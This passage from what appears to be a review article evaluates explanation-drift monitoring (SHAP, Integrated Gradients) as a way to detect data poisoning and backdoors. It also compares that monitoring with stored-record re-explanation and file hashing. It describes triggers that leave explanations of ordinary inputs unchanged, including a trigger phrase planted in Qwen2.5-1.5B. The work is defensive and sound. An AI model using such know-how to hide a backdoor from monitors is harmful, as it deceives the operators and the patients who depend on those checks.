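The ELI5 result is nevertheless the most suggestive. The weight for work type rose from −0.376 to 1.227, while the weight for age barely changed. In this dataset, "children" is one of the types of work, so relabeling two-year-olds could plausibly have raised the work-type weight. SHAP's change from BMI to gender has no obvious connection to the attack.

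The experiment's main weakness is the lack of a control. Imam compared one model trained on the original data with one trained on the altered data, but did not show how far the rankings move when the model is retrained on clean data. If BMI and gender have similar attributions, a new random seed alone could swap their ranks.

### How far clean retraining moves a ranking

How much the rankings ordinarily vary depends strongly on the model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several kinds of model and compared all 190 pairs of SHAP rankings for each kind. The average Jaccard overlap between the top-five lists was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a neural network. On average, two training runs of the neural network shared fewer than three of their top five features, so a change in one of those features would not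 be evidence of poisoning.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) isolates the effect of the seed by comparing explanations of the same test records across 50 models trained on the same data. The order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable, and the order of at least one pair changed in about half of the comparisons. When the test records also varied, the share of unstable pairs rose to 37%. Explaining different records can therefore cause some of what looks like a change in the model.

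Retraining on new data can also change the explanation of an unchanged record. In *ReasonX* (2026), two small decision trees trained with the same settings on separate halves of a census dataset gave different rules for the same person. Some rules that held for the first tree did not fully hold for the second.

Other models are much more consistent. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across five rounds of cross-validation, in which each model trains on a different four-fifths of the data. The average rank correlations on three intrusion datasets were 0.94, 0.91 and 0.84. Any two of these models shared three-quarters of their training data, so retraining on entirely new traffic could change the rankings more. In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in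 a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, models trained on different parts of the data also ranked features similarly, with a median weighted rank correlation above 0.9.

These results are based on different measures, so they don't give a general limit for normal variation. Even within one experiment, the amount of variation found can depend on the measure. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that when KernelSHAP explained a neural network repeatedly on a credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in up to 42.9% of comparisons between runs. Yet almost no comparisons exceeded the paper's threshold for the distance between attributions. A monitor should therefore record the sizes of the changes as well as the ranks.

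An operator can measure normal variation for a particular model by retraining it $M$ times on clean data. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the original model's explanations and those of clean retraining $i$, and let $d^*$ be the distance for the suspect model. The result is a standard p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:d_i\ge d^*\}}{M+1}$$

A small $p$ means that clean retraining rarely shifts the explanations as much as they shifted in the suspect model. With 19 clean retrainings, the smallest possible value is 0.05, so a stricter test needs more of them. Running more would have taken little compute for a dataset as small as Imam's. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* recomputed SHAP rankings for 100 random samples drawn from 165 patients and found the same leading features almost every time. A control for poisoning would also require retraining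 the model on each sample.

An unusually large distance would still not prove that an attacker was involved. The new training data might contain an accidental labeling error or reflect a real change in the patients. The test also needs data that the operator knows is clean, which may be hard to find after an attack.

### Poisoned models compared with clean ones

Few studies of poisoning make this comparison for explanations. *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) compared SHAP values from poisoned models with those from a clean one on 100 samples. The difference was not statistically significant with 20% of the data poisoned (p = 0.26), but it was with 30% (p = 0.0005). The second result shows that the poisoned and clean models' explanations differed, but the explanations of two clean models might differ too. With enough records, such a test can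 find a significant difference between almost any two models that aren't identical.

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows why repeated clean training matters, although it measured only accuracy. Its classifier averaged 85.5% over five random starts, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Accuracy stayed within that range when 5% or 10% of the attack records were relabeled as benign. A single clean run and a single poisoned run could therefore have differed by several points for reasons unrelated to the poisoning.

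*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) defines the effect of poisoning as the explanation drift in the poisoned setting minus the drift in the clean setting. Subtracting the clean drift is an improvement, but researchers also need to know how much that drift varies between runs.

The most informative comparison is by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They trained a linear model to predict which Telegram messages would be widely forwarded. A simulated attacker added a rare cue to widely forwarded messages in the training data, so the model learned to associate the cue with popularity. When the attacker later added the cue to other messages, the model wrongly predicted that 88% of them would be widely forwarded, compared with 28% without poisoning.

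Accuracy on validation data that matched the poisoned training data rose from 0.73 to 0.89, because the cue made the task easier. An operator who watched only accuracy would have thought that the model was improving. Shakhovska and colleagues also measured how far the model's overall attributions moved from a reference, and set a limit of 0.20:

| Condition | Explanation drift | Above the limit? |
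|---|---|---|
| No poisoned messages | 0.10 | No |
| Cue in 80% of the widely forwarded training messages | 0.18 | No |
| Clean data, 4,000 training messages | 0.13 | No |
| Clean data, only 300 training messages | 0.33 | Yes |
| Clean data, 70% of the model's weights removed to save computing power | 0.26 | Yes |

The paper emphasizes that explanation drift rose with the attack's success, with a correlation of 0.79. But its limit on drift would have accepted the heavily poisoned model and rejected two clean ones. Lowering the limit to 0.15 would catch the poisoned model, but the two clean models would still cause false alarms.

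The individual features were more revealing than the total. As the amount of poison increased, the cue's share of the attributions grew, and features from the cue made up half of the 20 largest increases. An analyst reading that list might have noticed odd text that should not predict popularity. In a table of vital signs or flow features, an attacker could use an ordinary feature as the cue, which would be harder to spot.

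### Compromise without a shift

A backdoor can leave the explanations of ordinary inputs unchanged. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that the attacker wants the model to behave like a clean one until the trigger appears. According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, security studies have installed backdoors in health care models with only 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of dataset size.

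Shakhovska and colleagues prove that a compromised model can match a clean one in every measure based on its predictions for ordinary data. Their construction is simple. Let $f$ be the clean model's score and $t(x)$ a feature that is zero in every ordinary record:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+W\,t(x)$$

The compromised model $f'$ gives the same scores as $f$ until $t$ becomes non-zero, and then its scores change by $W$. In a numerical test, the two models made identical predictions on ordinary data, but the compromised model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 as the hidden feature became active.

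They argue that finding such a model requires information about how it works, not only its predictions. But SHAP values for ordinary records may not provide this information. If $t$ is zero in both the explained record and the background data, it is zero in every mixture that SHAP submits. The two models then give the same output for every mixture, so their SHAP values are identical and $t$ gets an attribution of zero.

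Comparing the models' slopes for $t$ would show a difference, because the slope is $W$ in the compromised model and zero in the clean one. Shakhovska and colleagues used the coefficients of the linear Telegram model as the explanation, so the cue's weight was visible even though no ordinary message contained the cue. Their result therefore doesn't show that a monitor based on SHAP values for ordinary messages would have found the cue.

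An experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, supports this concern. They planted a trigger phrase in the training data and explained the model's answers with Integrated Gradients. With 20% of one class poisoned, the trigger worked 99% of the time, compared with 39% for the unpoisoned model. The explanations of clean messages showed no sign of the poisoning, which they report as a limit of their approach.

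SHAP's artificial mixtures can sometimes expose a trigger that consists of two ordinary values. Suppose that a detector gives a flow a score of 0.90 whatever the values of two features, *p* and *q*. An attacker changes it to return 0.10 if both features equal 1. The explained flow has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and the only background flow has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. Both flows still score 0.90, but SHAP also tests a mixture with *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, which scores 0.10. The attributions are

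$$\phi_p=\tfrac12\big[(0.10-0.90)+(0.90-0.90)\big]=-0.40,\qquad \phi_q=\tfrac12\big[(0.90-0.90)+(0.90-0.10)\big]=0.40$$

Both attributions were zero before the attack, so the change is obvious even though neither flow's score has changed. But if only one of 100 background flows has *q* = 1 and the rest have *q* = 0, the attributions shrink to −0.004 and 0.004. Finding a trigger this way depends on having suitable background data, and the defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is.

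An attacker doesn't need a trigger to leave attributions unchanged. Suppose someone subtracts 0.10 from every score of a ward alarm, so that it misses some patients. Every $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula falls by 0.10, but the differences between them stay the same, so SHAP's baseline changes and its attributions don't. A monitor should therefore store the baseline and the predictions along with the attributions. Baniecki and Biecek's survey shows that an attacker can also deliberately make a compromised model's explanations look normal.

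### Re-explaining a fixed set of records

The fixed reference records suggested earlier for checking the model can also help an operator narrow down the cause of a shift:

1. When the model goes into service, the operator stores several hundred varied records, including rare cases and known attacks.
2. The operator explains them and saves the attributions, predictions and baseline, along with the background data, software version and settings.
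3. At regular intervals, the operator explains the same records again with the deployed model and the stored settings.
4. The operator compares any change with the change in the explanations of live records.

TreeSHAP suits this test because it involves no random sampling. For other models, the operator can fix the seed and allow for tiny rounding differences between computers. A larger change in the stored records' explanations suggests that the model or the explainer has changed. If only the live explanations have changed, the cause is probably a change in the inputs.

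The earlier linear ward alarm makes the differences easy to see. The stored patient again has a heart rate of 112, and the background patients average 80:

| What happens | Stored patient's attribution | Stored patient's score | Average attribution of current patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | Same | 0.00 |
| Current patients' average heart rate rises to 95 | 0.32 | Same | 0.15 |
| The operator switches to background patients who average 105 | 0.07 | Same | −0.25 |
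| Someone halves the model's weight for heart rate | 0.16 | Changes | 0.00 |

In the last row, halving the weight changes the model substantially, but the average attribution of current patients stays at zero. A monitor that tracked only this average would not detect the change, so the operator also needs the stored records.

To tell whether the model or the explainer caused a shift, the operator can keep a trusted copy of the original model and explain it with the current software. If the copy's attributions have changed too, the cause is the explainer or the background data. Otherwise, the deployed model must differ from the copy.

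*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a measure that fits this test. For a fixed record and $K$ successive versions of a model, it averages the change in attributions from each version to the next:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\lVert\phi_{k+1}(x)-\phi_k(x)\rVert$$

This average could miss a slow change. If ten successive updates each raise one attribution by 0.02, the average change is only 0.02 but the total is 0.20. The operator should therefore also compare each version with the first, especially if an attacker could poison the training data gradually.

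How to interpret a shift depends on whether the operator has updated the model. If nobody was supposed to change the model, even a small shift needs an explanation. After routine retraining, the operator should expect shifts and compare them with those from clean retrainings.

The stored records should also pass through the same preparation steps as live ones. If the model is intact but software swaps two operating rooms before the data reaches it, the error will show up only if the records were stored in their original form, because records stored in their final form skip that step.

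### Checking the model file

Comparing cryptographic hashes is a simpler test for tampering. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one digit of the model's weights almost certainly produces a different code. The operator computes the hash when the model goes into service, stores it where an attacker can't change it, and later compares it with the deployed file's hash.

This test is better than monitoring explanations for finding a modified model file. It detects any later change to the file, including a hidden trigger that affects no explanation. It also takes little computing power, and changes in patients or traffic don't affect it.

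But a hash can't show that the original model was safe. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the operator hashes an already compromised model, and every later check succeeds. Routine retraining also changes the hash, whether the new data is clean or poisoned. Re-explaining stored records can at least show how the new version differs from the old one.

A file check also doesn't cover the software that prepares the data, or changes made to the model in memory after the program has loaded it. The stored records can reveal some of these problems because they test the running system. The two checks together give the following pattern:

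| Cause | Explanations of live records | Explanations of stored records | Hash of the model file | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs to an intact model | May change | Same | Same | Examine the records and their source |
| Data drift | Usually change | Same | Same | Compare recent inputs with older ones, then check performance |
| Routine retraining on clean data | May change | May change | Changes | Compare with several clean retrainings |
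| New background data | Change | Change if they use it too | Same | Repeat with the old background data |
| Sampling noise | Change between runs | Same if the seed is fixed | Same | Repeat with several seeds |
| Tampering with the model file | May change | May change | Changes | Restore a trusted copy |
| Poisoned data in a later retraining | May change | May change | Changes | Examine the new training data and compare with clean retrainings |
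| Poisoned data before the first check | No change from the reference | Same | Same | Examine the original training data and search for triggers |

Retraining on clean data and retraining on poisoned data produce the same pattern, so these checks can't show which one happened. Distinguishing adversarial inputs from drift also requires a closer look at the records. A model poisoned before the first check passes every later comparison, because the reference explanations came from the same poisoned model.

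A hospital that uses a vendor's model over the internet can't hash the model file, but it may be able to re-explain stored records with KernelSHAP. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest vendor-side audits, third-party evaluation and attested inference for such closed systems. Attested inference provides technical proof of which model produced an answer but, like a hash, doesn't show that the model's training data was clean.
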